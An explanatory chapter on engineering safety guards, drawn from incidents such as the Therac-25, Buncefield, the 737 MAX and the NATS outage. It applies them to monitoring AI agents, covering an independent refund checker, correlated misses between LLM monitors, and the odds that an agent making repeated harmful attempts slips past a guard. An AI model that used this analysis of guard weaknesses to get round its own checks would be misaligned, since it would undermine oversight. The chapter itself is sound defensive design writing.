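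At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, then corrected it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program checked for changes only at the start, so it missed her correction. It kept the beam settings for X-rays, while another part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position. The patient was supposed to get 180 rads. Later simulations suggest that he got between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, and he died five months later. In April the same error caused an overdose in a second patient at the clinic, who died three weeks later.

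A guard did trip in Tyler. The software shut off the beam after three high readings in a row, but the 0.3 seconds this took was too long. The overdose had also overwhelmed the radiation sensors, so the screen showed a dose of only 6 units out of 202. The software classed the event as a minor pause. The operator resumed treatment with a single key, as she had often done before, and the machine fired again.

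The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The software checked the turntable's position only if a one-byte variable was not zero, and it added 1 to that variable on every pass through a setup routine. A byte cannot count past 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" during one of those passes. The patient was prescribed 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

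The Therac-20 also had the error that caused the Tyler accidents. At a teaching centre in Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever new students started using it. After hearing about Tyler, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students were triggering the error by editing the settings in unusual ways. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error that killed two people in Tyler only blew fuses in Chicago. This is unusually clear evidence that an interlock prevents harm, though it comes from only one error.

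The interlock had also hidden the error. The Therac-20's safety record was evidence that its circuits worked but didn't show that its code was safe without them, and AECL reused some of that code in a machine that lacked those circuits. If someone had investigated the blown fuses earlier, they might have found the error before anyone got hurt.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL blamed a switch, redesigned it and claimed that the machine was now safer by at least five orders of magnitude, although its engineers had never reproduced the fault. When a patient in Yakima developed a strange burn that December, hospital staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that claim.

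The final repairs to the Therac-25 included an independent sensor for the turntable's position and a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent position check in September 1985, before four of the six accidents. That check could have prevented the last accident, in which the turntable was in the wrong position. It probably wouldn't have helped in Tyler, where the turntable was in the electron position, as the screen showed, but the beam was wrong. The single-pulse circuit is more useful because it measures the radiation itself, so it can also catch errors nobody has found yet.

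### Why control systems fail

HSE's *Out of control* (2003) analyses incidents in which industrial control systems failed. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes of the 34 incidents:

| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
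| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The PFD formula describes parts that break at random, but most of these incidents began with mistakes in specifying, building or later modifying the system. A second channel built to the same bad specification would fail in the same way, so the example's assumption that 10 percent of failures are shared may be too low. The sample is small, and its analysis dates from 1995. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often control systems work.

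### The high-level switch at Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at Buncefield, an oil depot in Hertfordshire, north of London. The tank had a gauge and an independent high-level switch. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards, explains why neither device prevented an overflow.

The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. and kept showing the same level while the tank filled. Three alarms were set at different heights, but all took their readings from that gauge, so none sounded. The switch should then have closed the inlet valves but didn't. Petrol began to spill at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, just after 6:00. The explosion and fire injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. Nobody died, partly because the industrial estate next door was quiet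 early on a Sunday.

The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and the horizontal position was for normal use. Lowering it was useful only if the switch was guarding against a low level. On Tank 912, it disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer had not explained this. The contractor's staff, who apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, left it off. After each test the lever could stay down or drop by itself, so testing the switch could leave it disabled. The manufacturer later added a pin that keeps the lever from going below horizontal.

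The gauge and the switch measured the level in different ways, so they were nominally independent. But one contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, maintained the gauge and had installed the switch, and the same site managers failed to supervise either properly. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and nobody had found out why. The Competent Authority notes that the unreliable gauge and the disabled switch each made the site more dependent on the other.

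Fourteen times in just over three months is about 50 times a year. Supervisors usually noticed in time, but if they had missed one case in ten, the switch would have faced five demands a year. At that rate, a working switch with a PFD of 0.88 percent would allow an overflow about every 23 years, compared with every 114 years at one demand a year, while a switch with its lever down would fail on the first demand.

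### How often people defeat machine guards

The switch at Buncefield was disabled by mistake, but factory workers often disable interlocks on purpose. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports a survey of safety experts in German metalworking, who returned 940 questionnaires. On average, the experts estimated that workers had permanently defeated 14 percent of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23 percent.

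The researchers also examined 202 actual cases. People often defeated guards while setting up a machine or clearing a fault, partly because the guard kept them from seeing what the machine was doing. On some machines, certain tasks were impossible with the guard in force. Defeating it also made work faster, often with no penalty, and operators rated the danger much lower than inspectors did. According to DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, most of the machines were recent and carried the European CE safety mark, so old equipment was not the main problem.

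A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, ran from 2020 to 2022 and had 839 participants. They estimated that safeguards were permanently defeated on 10 percent of machines and temporarily on another 17.2 percent. The total of about 27 percent is not directly comparable with the older study's 37 percent, because the new survey counts machines instead of protective devices and covers many industries. In wood and metal companies, the closest match to the older study, the estimate was 39.6 percent, which shows no clear sign of progress. Even so, 57 percent of all participants believed the practice had declined over ten years.

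Participants reported the most tampering with guards that open, such as interlocked doors. About 45 percent said that people defeated these frequently or permanently, compared with 15 percent for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. People again defeated safeguards most often during troubleshooting, and half of the participants knew of a case in which a manager knew about it.

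Where managers tolerated defeating guards, 37 percent of participants reported that it had led to an accident, compared with 18 percent elsewhere. Tolerance may well cause accidents, but this comparison can't prove it, because people who know about one of these problems in their company may also be more likely to know about the other. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) estimates that defeated guards lead to around 10,000 injuries a year in Germany. All these figures are estimates by people who chose to answer a survey about defeated guards, so they may be too high.

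Even if estimates of how often people defeat interlocks are twice too high, defeat matters more than hardware failure. If people have permanently switched off 5 percent of interlocks, and the rest have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.88 percent, then 5.8 percent of demands fail. Adding a second channel reduces this only to 5.1 percent, while a guard that people are willing to leave on could reduce it to below 1 percent.

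### What carries over to software agents

The refund agent from earlier could have a safeguard similar to a valve that shuts when the power fails. A separate service would hold the key to the payment system and send a refund only after running its own check. If the service crashed, refunds would stop. By default, a crashed hook in Claude Code usually lets the action through. The service should also read the amount from the final payment instruction rather than from the agent's description of it, just as the Therac-25's new circuit measured the beam instead of using the settings on the screen.

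Such a guard needs regular tests. The shop could send a 10,000-dollar refund request to a dummy account every week, confirm that the service refuses it, and then confirm that the test hasn't left the limit switched off. Someone should also investigate when the guard refuses a real request, since even a harmless refusal may be the first sign of a serious bug. If staff sometimes have to make unusually large refunds, they need an approved way to do so, because the German surveys suggest that they will otherwise find their own way to get around the limit.

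Shared failures are probably a bigger problem for agents than for valves. A developer might have two language models review each action, but models trained on similar text are likely to miss some of the same things. If the second model shares a tenth of the first model's misses, adding it can reduce misses by a factor of ten at most. A spending limit in ordinary code would fail for different reasons, so it may add more protection than a second model.

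The probability of failure on demand (PFD) carries over only to narrow guards, because it requires a well-defined demand. "The petrol reaches this height" and "a refund exceeds 1,000 dollars" both qualify. "The agent does something harmful" does not, because an agent with email, a database and a payment tool can do harm in more ways than anyone can list. Even a refund limit that works perfectly would not stop the agent from leaking a customer file.

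Software failure rates are also hard to estimate. A valve wears out, but software gives the same wrong answer whenever the same conditions recur, so its failure rate depends on how often they do. An attacker can look for those conditions. After the accidents, AECL's new safety analysis used one generic failure rate for all software errors. Leveson and Turner compare this to giving every kind of car failure the same rate, and leave open whether anyone can measure software failure rates at all.

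If a guard catches all of 3,000 harmful test requests, its miss rate is below 0.1 percent with about 95 percent confidence. This holds only for requests that resemble those in the test set. If the guard is a language model, each new version needs new tests.

An agent can also place far more demands on a guard than a tank does. If an agent tries 100 different harmful actions, and a guard has a 0.88 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 59 percent. HSE advises that a trip should not reset itself. If the payment service likewise locks the agent out after three refusals until a person has looked at them, the chance falls to under 3 percent.

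## Plausibility monitors and fallback actions

A plausibility monitor checks whether readings contradict each other, so it can catch a wrong value that is within the normal range. At Buncefield, the gauge on Tank 912 stuck at an ordinary level while petrol was still flowing into the tank. A range check would have accepted that reading, but a plausibility monitor could have flagged it because the level should have kept rising.

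### The residual test

The most common check of this kind is the residual test. A model predicts what a sensor should read, and the difference between the measured and predicted values is the residual. The monitor trips when the residual exceeds a threshold τ:

|measured − predicted| > τ

Suppose a tank with a floor area of 500 square metres receives 600 cubic metres of petrol an hour. The level should rise 1.2 metres an hour, or 2 centimetres a minute. If the gauge sticks and the threshold τ is 10 centimetres, the monitor trips after five minutes. At Buncefield, the petrol spilled two and a half hours after the gauge stuck.

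The prediction can also be wrong. If the flow meter reads 2 percent too high, the predicted level rises above the true level by another 2.4 centimetres every hour, which causes a false alarm after about four hours. To avoid this, the monitor can predict only the rise over the last half hour. The error then stays at 1.2 centimetres, and a stuck gauge still trips the monitor in about five minutes.

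For a moving machine, the model also has to get the timing right. Forrai, Neelgundmath and colleagues, in *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how a car responds at low speed when its controller requests an acceleration. In their model, the car doesn't respond for 0.3 seconds. Its acceleration reaches 63 percent of the requested value 0.5 seconds after the request and 95 percent after 0.9 seconds. A monitor that compared the car's braking directly with the request would produce a large residual at the start of every hard stop. A monitor that compares it with the model's prediction can use a much tighter threshold. If the controller requests braking of 4 m/s², the model predicts 3.8 m/s² after 0.9 seconds, so a sensor reading of only 0.5 m/s² at that point probably means something has failed.

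Noise limits how tight the threshold can be. If the noise follows a bell curve and τ is three standard deviations, 0.27 percent of readings exceed it by chance. At 100 readings a second, that means a false alarm about every four seconds. Designers often require several readings in a row above the threshold. Requiring five almost eliminates false alarms from random noise and delays a real alarm by only 0.05 seconds. It doesn't prevent false alarms on hills, because a 10 percent slope changes the car's acceleration by about 1 m/s² for as long as the slope lasts. The model has to include the slope, or the threshold has to allow for it. A looser threshold misses more faults and lets an attacker introduce larger errors by keeping each false reading just below it.

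### Comparing redundant sensors

A second sensor can replace the model. The monitor then compares two readings of the same quantity, with a threshold that covers the sensors' tolerances and any real difference between their locations. If the readings differ by more than the threshold, at least one is wrong, but the monitor can't tell which. With three sensors, the system can use the middle reading, which stays reasonable if any one sensor fails. Like two-out-of-three voting between interlocks, this can fail when two sensors have the same fault. For example, if ice freezes two sensors at the same angle, the middle reading is wrong and the working sensor looks faulty.

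### The torque monitor in a car engine

In most modern petrol and diesel cars, a computer reads the accelerator pedal and controls the engine's air, fuel and ignition, so a software error could make the car accelerate by itself. A fixed limit on torque, the engine's turning force, would be little use, because ordinary overtaking needs as much torque as a dangerous surge would produce.

German carmakers developed a common solution, known as the E-Gas monitoring concept. Alongside the program that runs the engine, a separate torque monitor calculates how much torque the pedal position permits, with allowances for idling and cruise control. It also uses quantities such as air flow and ignition timing to estimate how much torque the engine is producing. The monitor trips if the estimate stays above the permitted value for longer than a set time, usually a fraction of a second.

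If the driver's foot is off the pedal, the permitted torque might be 30 newton-metres. An estimated torque of 150 would then trip the monitor, although 150 would be normal with the pedal halfway down. Too little torque doesn't trip it, because a car that fails to accelerate is usually less dangerous than one that accelerates when the driver doesn't intend it to.

The torque monitor runs on the same processor as the engine program, so a faulty processor could disable both. An independent chip therefore keeps sending the processor test questions and can shut down the throttle if the answers are wrong. The pedal has two sensors, often designed so that one gives half the voltage of the other. If their wires touch, the voltages become equal and the computer detects the fault. If the sensors were identical, equal voltages would be normal, so the computer could not detect the fault this way.

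After the monitor trips, the computer can cut power to the throttle motor, and a spring moves the throttle to a nearly closed position. The computer can also cut off fuel above a low engine speed. The driver can still steer, brake and creep to the side of the road. But the monitor doesn't trip when a driver presses the accelerator instead of the brake, because the torque matches the pedal position.

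### The missing comparison on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, but its automatic trim relied on only one at a time. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft, FAA (2020), describes the faults and their repair.

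When the angle of attack was high, the trim function, called MCAS, pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. This made the control column feel heavier to the pilot, as the regulations require. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor was wrong by 21 degrees, according to FlightGlobal's account of the Indonesian investigators' findings. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, and nobody had noticed.

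The electronics could detect a broken circuit in a sensor and mark its data as invalid. But a sensor that was miscalibrated or bent by a bird still sent a normal electrical signal, so the computer treated the wrong angle as valid. A range check might not have helped either, because an aircraft close to a stall also has a high angle of attack. The error was obvious only when the reading was compared with the other sensor's.

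MCAS then repeated the erroneous command. It could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, which took about nine seconds. If the pilots countered it with the electric trim switch, MCAS reset when they released the switch and could push the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabilizer further, regardless of its current position, and MCAS had no cap on the total movement. Eventually the pilots couldn't hold the nose up with the control column.

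The aircraft had a message that told pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. Boeing had intended the message to be standard. The final safeguard was the crew, who could switch off the trim motor. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had done this and landed safely, and the FAA took their success as evidence that an average crew could handle the fault. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered pilots to follow a revised procedure, but the Ethiopian crash followed four months later.

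Boeing's new software ignores the angle of attack for MCAS if the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Boeing chose this threshold to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for brief differences in the airflow on either side of the fuselage. The Lion Air error was almost four times the threshold. When the difference exceeds the threshold, the software disables MCAS and shows an alert that requires no action from the crew. This fallback is easy because the aircraft flies normally without MCAS except in unusual manoeuvres.

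An error of 5 degrees would still pass, so the new software also limits what MCAS can do with bad data. MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it must stop while the pilots still have enough control with the column. Another monitor compares the two flight computers and can stop wrong trim commands from either.

The comparison would probably have kept MCAS from acting on the Lion Air flight, but the crew would still have had to deal with the bad sensor's other effects, including a false stall warning and disagreeing speed and altitude readings. According to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), the investigators also blamed inadequate training and poor maintenance.

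### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

Switching off MCAS does little harm, but flight-plan software is much harder to do without. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a single flight plan shut down the software that processes plans for NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the UK. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the CAA, the UK's aviation regulator, explains how this happened.

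The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and it was valid. The software misread it in four steps:

1. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, converted the plan to another format and added extra waypoints, the named points along a route.
2. NATS's software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and then looked for the exit point. It accepted an exit point only if the airline's original plan also contained it.
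3. The first two candidates were waypoints that Eurocontrol had added, so the software rejected them.
4. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

The flight therefore seemed to leave UK airspace long before it entered. The software raised a critical error and disconnected itself so that it couldn't send corrupt data to air traffic controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan and disconnected itself too. All this took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same program on the same kind of hardware. NATS and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the review panel that the backup's main purpose was to cover hardware failures.

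Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the software handled 800 an hour at busy times. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11 a.m., 60 from 12:30 p.m. and 30 from 1 p.m. Automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m., and the last restrictions ended just after 6 p.m. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of them through cancellations and 95,000 through delays of over three hours. The panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. NATS reports that about three quarters of planned flights still operated and that the failure caused no safety incidents.

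Engineers took hours to find the cause because the bad plan stayed at the front of a queue. Whenever they reconnected the software, it received the same plan and stopped again. NATS contacted the supplier only after four hours, and the supplier's engineers then isolated the plan in about 20 minutes.

### Why the software didn't reject one plan

The obvious response would have been to set this plan aside for a person to enter by hand. Staff already did that with the small number of plans that the software rejected in normal operation. NATS and its supplier gave the panel several reasons why the design didn't do so here:

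- Flight-plan messages build on each other. If an early message is missing, a later change to the same flight may produce corrupt data.
- The error interrupted the program before it reached the step that would have removed the plan from the queue.
- The program couldn't tell whether the problem affected one plan or many, so a full stop with an alarm seemed safest.

The panel still thought that the software should have been able to quarantine the plan, and later evidence supports this. In June 2024 NATS tested the original 2018 version and found that it would have sent the plan for manual handling and continued with the rest. That version had a separate check for nonsensical routes, which the supplier left out when it rewrote much of the program in 2021. NATS had never known that the check existed (CAA addendum, July 2024).

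A rate cap could address the reasonable concern about many bad plans. The software could quarantine individual plans and stop completely only if, say, five failed within ten minutes. It could also send any later messages about a quarantined flight to the person handling that flight. The backup should never have received a plan that had just stopped the main system, and the supplier agreed with hindsight that the design should have prevented this.

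NATS estimated that a manual fallback able to handle 80 percent of the normal load would require about 200 more staff in the busiest seven months of the year, at £10.75 million annually. Even if the extra staff had prevented the entire loss, hiring them would pay for itself only if such failures happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected manual entry to cause more typing errors, which could endanger flights. Quarantining the plan would have required a person to enter only one flight by hand.

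### Choosing a fallback action

The best fallback depends on how the rest of the system uses the value or action that the guard rejected.

| Fallback action | When it works well | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop everything | Stopping is safe, and others can wait | Others depend on the service |
| Reject one item | The items are mostly independent | Later items build on the missing one |
| Clamp to the limit | A smaller action is still useful | The new value is still wrong, or no longer fits related values |
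| Hold the last good value | The true value changes slowly | The old value becomes misleading |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | The simpler controller can keep the system safe | The handover comes too late, or both controllers rely on the same bad data |

Clamping suits the 737 MAX's stabilizer because any smaller movement leaves the pilots with more control, but it was unsuitable for Aave's price cap, where the program reduced an exchange rate without changing the corresponding date.

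How long a system can hold an old value depends on how fast the true value changes:

longest holding time = largest tolerable error ÷ fastest rate of change

If the tank from the earlier example can tolerate an error of 10 centimetres and fills at 2 centimetres a minute, its controller can rely on a reading for five minutes. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers nearly 14 metres a second, so if it can tolerate an error of half a metre in its distance from an obstacle, it can rely on a reading for only 0.04 seconds. Cloudflare's list of bot features would probably have stayed useful for hours.

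NATS fell back on old values during its outage. Its systems always store the next four hours of flight data, so controllers could keep working after the software stopped. But aircraft change their routes, speeds and departure times, and staff had to type in every change. NATS estimates that after about two hours the changes come faster than people can enter them. A larger store would have gained little time, because the extra data would also have been out of date.

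A self-driving car faces the same problem because its planned path is a prediction that needs constant replacement. Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, built a supervisor that trips if no valid new path arrives within a set time. They cite a safety benchmark of 100 milliseconds for the car's response, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres.

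Their supervisor also checks whether the car could physically follow the path. For example, a car's tightest turn depends on its wheelbase L and its largest steering angle δ:

smallest turning radius = L / tan δ

With a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and a maximum steering angle of 35 degrees, a car's smallest turning radius is 4 metres, so a path that includes a turn with a 3-metre radius must be wrong. Each evaluation took about 1.1 milliseconds on a small automotive processor. The supervisor did not yet check for obstacles, so it could approve a smooth path into a wall, and its fallback action was unfinished.

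### Simplex: handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which Chow, Richmond and colleagues describe in *Certified Control*, gives the system a second controller to fall back on. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine and can use methods that are hard to verify, such as neural networks. A simpler controller, which engineers have carefully developed and checked, is ready to take over. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, in which a complex controller flies the aircraft and a secondary one uses control rules based on those of the older 747.

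The difficult part is deciding when to switch. The designers first define the safe states, such as those in which a car isn't touching anything. They then find the recovery region, the smaller set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the car safe. The switch has to happen before the car leaves this region, because afterwards even a perfect backup may not prevent a crash.

Forrai and colleagues give a formula for the distance a car needs from the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle is stationary, the formula becomes:

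d = d₀ + vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

Here v is the car's speed, T is the time before it starts to brake, a is how hard it might accelerate during that time, b is how hard it can brake, and d₀ is the gap that should remain. At 50 kilometres an hour, with T = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and d₀ = 2 m, the car needs about 28 metres. The braking distance alone is 16 metres, so a designer who ignored the delay would switch controllers far too late.

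The simple controller also needs a safe manoeuvre. Forrai and colleagues list three: stopping in the lane, stopping in the emergency lane, or driving slowly along the emergency lane to the nearest garage. Stopping in the lane needs the least equipment but can cause a rear-end collision. Driving to a garage disrupts other traffic less but requires working steering and sensors for much longer. In their design, a diagnostic system also monitors the backup. If the backup fails, the main controller makes the emergency stop while it still can.

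The main controller should not regain control as soon as the car re-enters the recovery region, because it could immediately drive back to the edge, and the two controllers would keep alternating. Designers can require the car to be well inside the region before switching back, or leave the backup in control until a person has checked the car.

### The F-16's automatic recovery

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision system, applies the same idea with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path barely clears the ground, the aircraft is at the edge of its recovery region and the system takes over. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

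Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system with a generous safety margin would interrupt them constantly. The rule against nuisance activations therefore makes Auto GCAS wait until the last 1.5 seconds. In a 45-degree dive at 250 metres a second, an aircraft pulling up at five times the force of gravity loses about 450 metres of height. Each second of waiting loses another 180 metres. The system can safely wait this long only because its predictions are accurate and it reacts much faster than a person.

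By 2021 Auto GCAS had saved at least ten pilots, and the number has probably risen since. These saves are better evidence than we have for most guards, because an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot will very likely crash if nothing intervenes. By contrast, nobody knows what the stock market would have done without a trading halt.

Like MCAS, Auto GCAS depends on good data, so it turns off when a subsystem it needs has failed. The pilot then flies without its protection, which is acceptable because the guard is rarely needed.

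### Certified control

Simplex works well when control is the hardest part of the job. In a self-driving car, interpreting the sensor data is harder. If both controllers rely on the same neural network to find obstacles, and the network misses a pedestrian, neither will brake.

Chow and colleagues argue that an ordinary monitor for a self-driving car can't meet all three of its requirements: being simple enough to verify, intervening only when there is real danger, and preventing collisions in a wide range of conditions. For example, a laser scanner detects snowflakes as well as solid objects. A simple monitor that brakes for a few nearby reflections will brake for snow, but if it ignores them, the car may hit a motorcycle. A monitor that can tell the difference needs complex software, which is hard to verify.

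In certified control, the main controller does the complex work and has to give the monitor evidence for its conclusion. To continue straight ahead, it submits a certificate with the proposed action and a selection of laser readings. Each reading shows that the line from the scanner to some distant point is clear. The scanner signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which to submit but can't forge any. The monitor checks only that the readings cover the lane, with no gap wide enough to hide an obstacle, so it doesn't need to recognise snow.

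Chow and colleagues tested this on a small model car, with confetti as snow. The controller left out the reflections from the confetti, and the remaining readings were dense enough for the monitor to approve. They then made the controller wrongly discard reflections from plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. This left gaps in the readings, so the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 82 lines of code, while the controller had 2,231, most of them in standard libraries.

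The permitted gap determines how large an obstacle the monitor can miss. With one setting, it could rule out obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide at a distance of 3.7 metres, but only those at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles an hour. At 96 metres, it could therefore rule out a car but not a motorcycle. A smaller permitted gap requires more readings and more time to check them.

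Lane markings were harder to check because they are a convention, not a physical obstacle. The controller submitted a camera image and the lines it had found, and the monitor checked that the lines were parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. The monitor caught several mistakes in recordings of real driving, but it also rejected correct lines when the paint had faded or other cars hid the markings. Each check took 0.18 seconds, which Chow and colleagues consider too slow for a real car.

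A later version used laser readings to check that the lines lay on the ground, after reports of cars steering towards concrete barriers because of bright reflections. In a test with one line of tape on a raised platform, the monitor correctly rejected it. But the controller also supplied the ground's location, without evidence, and the monitor had to rely on it.

The refund agent could use a similar arrangement. It would submit the order number rather than just a request for 100 dollars, and the checker would look up the price and any earlier refunds itself. The agent could search through a long, confusing email exchange to find the right order, while the checker would need only a few lines of code.

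Certified control still depends on the sensors. A signature proves which sensor produced a reading but not that the reading is correct, so Lion Air's miscalibrated sensor could have signed its wrong angle. The monitor would still have needed the other sensor's reading to detect the error.

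## False alarms and overridden warnings

The lane-marking monitor that Chow and colleagues built sometimes rejected correct lines. A single false alarm usually does little harm, but a guard can raise hundreds of them for each real error it catches.

### How many trips are correct

Three numbers determine what share of a guard's trips are correct: the base rate p, the detection rate d (the share of harmful actions that trip the guard) and the false-alarm rate f (the share of harmless actions that trip it).

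share of trips that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a company's software takes a million actions, of which 10 are harmful. A sensitive guard that catches 90 percent of the harmful actions and trips on 1 percent of the harmless ones would catch 9 harmful actions and raise about 10,000 false alarms. An absurdity bound that catches half of the harmful actions and trips on 0.001 percent of the harmless ones would catch 5 and raise about 10 false alarms.

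| | Sensitive guard | Absurdity bound |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 10 |
| Correct trips | 1 in about 1,100 | 1 in 3 |

Most of the sensitive guard's alarms are false because few actions are harmful, which many people overlook. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to software that looks for break-ins to computer systems, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector. Catching all 10 harmful actions would raise the sensitive guard's share of correct alarms only from one in 1,100 to one in 1,000, while cutting its false alarms to a tenth would raise it to about one in 110.

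### When a trip is worth its cost

A guard can be worth having even if most of its trips are false. Let q be the probability that an action is harmful, given what the guard has measured. Let H be the harm that stopping a harmful action prevents, and C the cost of interrupting a harmless one. The guard should trip when the expected harm avoided exceeds the expected cost of interrupting:

qH > (1 − q)C, which is the same as q > C / (C + H)

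If a wrong refund loses the shop $10,000 and having a clerk check a refund costs $5 in time and delay, the guard should stop any refund with more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being wrong. Where a false alarm is expensive, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant, the probability of error needed to justify a stop is much higher.

One in 1,100 of the sensitive guard's trips is correct, so on average they pass this test. The guard saves $90,000 in wrong refunds and costs $50,000 in checks, for a net gain of $40,000. But the absurdity bound saves $50,000 and costs only about $50. The sensitive guard catches four more wrong refunds but raises 9,990 more false alarms, or about 2,500 for each extra catch. Checking those 2,500 costs about $12,500, which is more than the $10,000 saved by the catch. If a wrong refund cost $20,000, the tighter limit would be better. A designer should therefore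 look at the actions that fall between two possible limits, and choose the tighter one only if checking those actions saves more than it costs.

This calculation assumes that the clerk notices every wrong refund the guard holds. After a thousand correct refunds in a row, a clerk will probably approve the next one with little thought. If the clerk catches only half of the wrong refunds among the 10,000 that the sensitive guard holds, that guard prevents 4.5 losses. The absurdity bound holds only 15 refunds, so the clerk can easily check them all carefully, and if the clerk does, the bound prevents 5 losses. It still misses five wrong refunds, which the clerk can't catch because the bound never holds them.

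Guards that monitor users over time can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for network security, because acting on every signal is costly when hackers are rare and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. With 10 hackers among a million users and the sensitive guard's error rates, a user who trips the guard twice has about a 1 in 13 chance of being a hacker, and one who trips it three times has about an 88 percent chance. These figures hold only if false alarms are independent, and an honest user with odd habits may trip the guard every day. Waiting also gives a real hacker more time.

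### Dose limits on infusion pumps

Researchers have measured responses to frequent warnings most thoroughly in hospitals. A nurse programs the rate at which an infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein, and one wrong entry can make that rate absurd. APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, describes a newborn's pump set to 304 millilitres an hour instead of 3.4. In another case, someone entered a nitroglycerin order in micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of micrograms per minute, and the patient received 60 times the intended dose.

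"Smart" infusion pumps contain a drug library with dose limits for each drug. At a soft limit, the pump displays a warning, and the nurse can confirm the dose and continue. At a hard limit, the nurse has to enter a different dose or leave the library and run the pump in basic mode, which has no dose limits. Some pumps also warn when a single change exceeds a set percentage of the current rate.

In a 2005 controlled trial, Rothschild and colleagues tested smart pumps on heart-surgery patients at a Boston hospital. They switched the warnings off for eight weeks, on for eight weeks, then off and on again, over 744 admissions. They found 14 preventable injuries from drugs and 73 potentially harmful errors that nobody intercepted with the warnings off, compared with 11 and 82 with the warnings on. Serious errors per day of pump use were slightly more common with the warnings on, but the difference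 could easily be due to chance. Nurses bypassed the drug library in about a quarter of infusions.

The researchers later wrote on PSNet, a US patient safety website, that the pumps in the trial had prevented several life-threatening events, although serious errors had not fallen significantly. Three quarters of the infusions still had limits, so bypassing the limits can't fully explain why there was no significant fall. The most common errors involved wrong infusion rates and drugs whose doses nurses keep adjusting to the patient's response, and a wrong adjustment often stays within the normal range. The trial is good evidence against a large fall in ordinary errors, but it was too small to measure an effect on rare, massive overdoses.

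Other studies are more favourable. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) cites one study that found 80 percent fewer infusion errors and another that found 70 percent fewer reported errors. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the Boston trial if they credit the pumps with the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) found a benefit but also more alerts for nurses.

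The largest recent dataset covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, who work for the pump maker Baxter, report these rates:

| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% |
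| Large change in rate | 20.3 | 97.8% |

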